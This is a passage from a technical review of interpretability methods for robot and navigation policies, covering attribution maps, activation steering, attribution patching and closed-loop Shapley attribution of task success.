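| Model | ISS, top 1% | IG, top 1% | ISS, top 10% | IG, top 10% | ISS, top 50% | IG, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
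| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The pixels ISS scored highest matched people's choices better than IG's did, although the gap for NaVILA is tiny. Over the top half of the pixels, the two methods hardly differ. Makowski and colleagues suspect that IG's maps are diffuse because gradients fade over the long path from the output back to the pixels. The methods also explain different outputs (a planned position for ISS, the probability of some tokens for IG), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients.

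Agreement with people also doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model. If a policy relies on a patch of carpet that people didn't mark, an accurate map will score badly. A random map would score the marked share of the image, which the researchers don't report. That share must be at least 0.2, because 40% of the top-ranked half of AwareVLN's ISS maps falls inside the marked regions.

The researchers judged the token activation maps only by eye. The maps highlighted objects such as stairs and doors when the model wrote the words for them, but were noisy for "move forward", which doesn't correspond to any one object.

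They also steered the models by changing internal activations during a run, without changing the weights. In AwareVLN, which sometimes reasons in words before acting, switching to a fisheye camera cut the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. The researchers took the average activations when the model reasoned, subtracted the average when it acted directly, and added a multiple of the difference to one layer. Adding half the difference raised the share to 20%, and adding four times the difference raised it to 100%. Adding random vectors never raised it above 3%.

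On a real robot, the unsteered model succeeded in 37.2% of trials. When a trial failed, an operator switched on the steering, which raised the total success rate to 74.4%. But the steered model got a second chance at those trials, and the researchers don't report how often the unsteered model would have recovered if given one. The simulator results are stronger evidence that the chosen direction controls whether the model reasons. None of the steering experiments test the heatmaps, because the researchers didn't use attribution scores to find the directions.

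### Estimating the effect of swapping an activation

Gradients can also estimate the results of interventions inside a network. Activation patching runs the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, for example with "left" changed to "right" in the instruction. It then repeats the corrupted run with one internal activation, *a*, replaced by its value from the clean run, and measures the change in some output, *M*. Each such swap, called an interchange intervention, requires another run.

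Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the swaps at once with a first-order approximation:

effect of the swap ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken in the corrupted run

This needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. But saturation is again a problem. Suppose the swapped activation is the braking policy's proximity, which is 0.9 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. The slope of the logit at 0 is 12, so the estimate is 0.9 · 12 = 10.8, but the true effect is 6.

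IG averages the gradient between the two values, which gives the correct answer of 6. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of this for language models because it is more accurate. The plain estimate has a mixed record in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects in one language model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, and proposed fixes for both.

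In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi applied both kinds of patching to two flow-matching policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions, naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the whole instruction. For the output M, they used the flow-matching loss, which is the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated difference u₁ − u₀.

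The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects of swapping for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance. The worst errors in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In several layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive while the true effects were strongly negative, and Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that a threshold or saturation is the cause. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain the poor estimates. Anyone using attribution patching on a new policy therefore needs to check a sample of the estimates with real swaps.

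Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the policy is not very sensitive to whether the named object is present. But the loss compares every prediction with the demonstration for the original instruction. If "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", the loss is high whether the policy correctly reaches for the right plate or produces a motion that fits neither instruction. The study shows that words influence the motion, as Wulff and Cangelosi say, but showing that the policies follow them correctly would require letting the robot act.

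### From a changed action to a failed task

A large change in one action may do no harm if the policy corrects it, while small changes can add up. Suppose the car corrects a tenth of its offset from the middle of the lane at each step. Blanking patch A pushes it 0.04 lane widths once, and blanking patch B pushes it 0.01 lane widths in the same direction at every step. A one-step test at the first push gives A four times the score of B. But the offset from A soon fades, while the offset from B grows towards 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 lane widths. If the car fails at an offset of 0.05, only blanking B causes a failure.

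On Meta-World, Agrawal and colleagues found such a mismatch between one-step and closed-loop results. In the one-step test, they blanked patches without letting the robot act on the altered images, and measured the distance between the new plan and the original. AGVP scored slightly better at most settings. For example, masking 40% of the patches moved the plan by 19.03 for AGVP and 18.05 for GRAF-VLA. But when the robot acted on the altered images, GRAF-VLA's patches mattered far more for success. One possible reason is that the distance appears to cover all 50 planned actions, although the robot carries out only 15. AGVP also scored slightly better in the one-step test on LIBERO, where the closed-loop results agreed for small numbers of patches.

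The navigation models showed a similar mismatch when Makowski and colleagues blurred the models' stored images. AwareVLN's next move changed relatively little, but its success rate fell from 58% to 16% with 90% of the images blurred. CorrectNav's moves were more sensitive to blurring, but its success rate fell only from 56% to 36%. The comparison of sensitivity is rough because the models plan different numbers of steps and the researchers rescaled each model's scores separately.

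One-step scores can still predict success across tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of π0.5's top-scoring patches that lay on irrelevant background. Over 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, using the best of five cut-offs. However, 23 of the tasks were new to the policy. Unfamiliarity could make the policy both focus on the background and fail, so the correlation doesn't show that focusing on the background caused the failures.

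Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, attribute success itself. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-arm policy with two cameras, on 30 LIBERO tasks.

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases where the robot's movements change.
2. Treat each type of input in each phase as a block, for example the wrist camera during the second phase. The input types are the two cameras, the robot's state and the instruction.
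3. Restart the task and replace the chosen blocks with an average image, an average state or an empty instruction. The robot acts on these inputs, and every later observation comes from wherever it has ended up.
4. Record whether the task succeeds, and calculate each block's Shapley value from 128 random orders of restoring the blocks.

A task with five phases has 20 blocks, so the calculation takes 128 · 21 = 2,688 runs. Trying every combination would take about a million.

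The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, which a single ranking for the whole task would hide. In LIBERO's spatial tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the robot's state mattered more later.

Kim and Park compared their ranking with one based on how much replacing a block changes the immediate action. They replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and summarised the loss of success in a score, where a higher score means the top-ranked blocks mattered more. Their method scored 0.810, the immediate-action ranking 0.670 and a random ranking 0.278. When they kept only the top blocks and replaced everything else, the scores were 0.104, 0.030 and 0.005, in the same order, so a few blocks were rarely enough to complete a task.

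The test favors IMPACT-VLA because it uses the same replacements and measure of success as that method. The one-step ranking still did far better than chance, so a one-step score is a reasonable way to choose which inputs to test in full runs. But it doesn't show whether the robot will fail without an input, and it can't reliably show which of two good rankings is better. Both rankings here come from replacing inputs, so the result doesn't show how well gradients would do.

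Full runs also show when one input makes up for another. Kim and Park examined pairs in which a later input seemed to duplicate an earlier one. In an average of 62.5% of these pairs across tasks, the later input helped rescue the task after the earlier one was lost. The robot's hand didn't return to its original path, so even comparing whole trajectories would have misjudged these cases.
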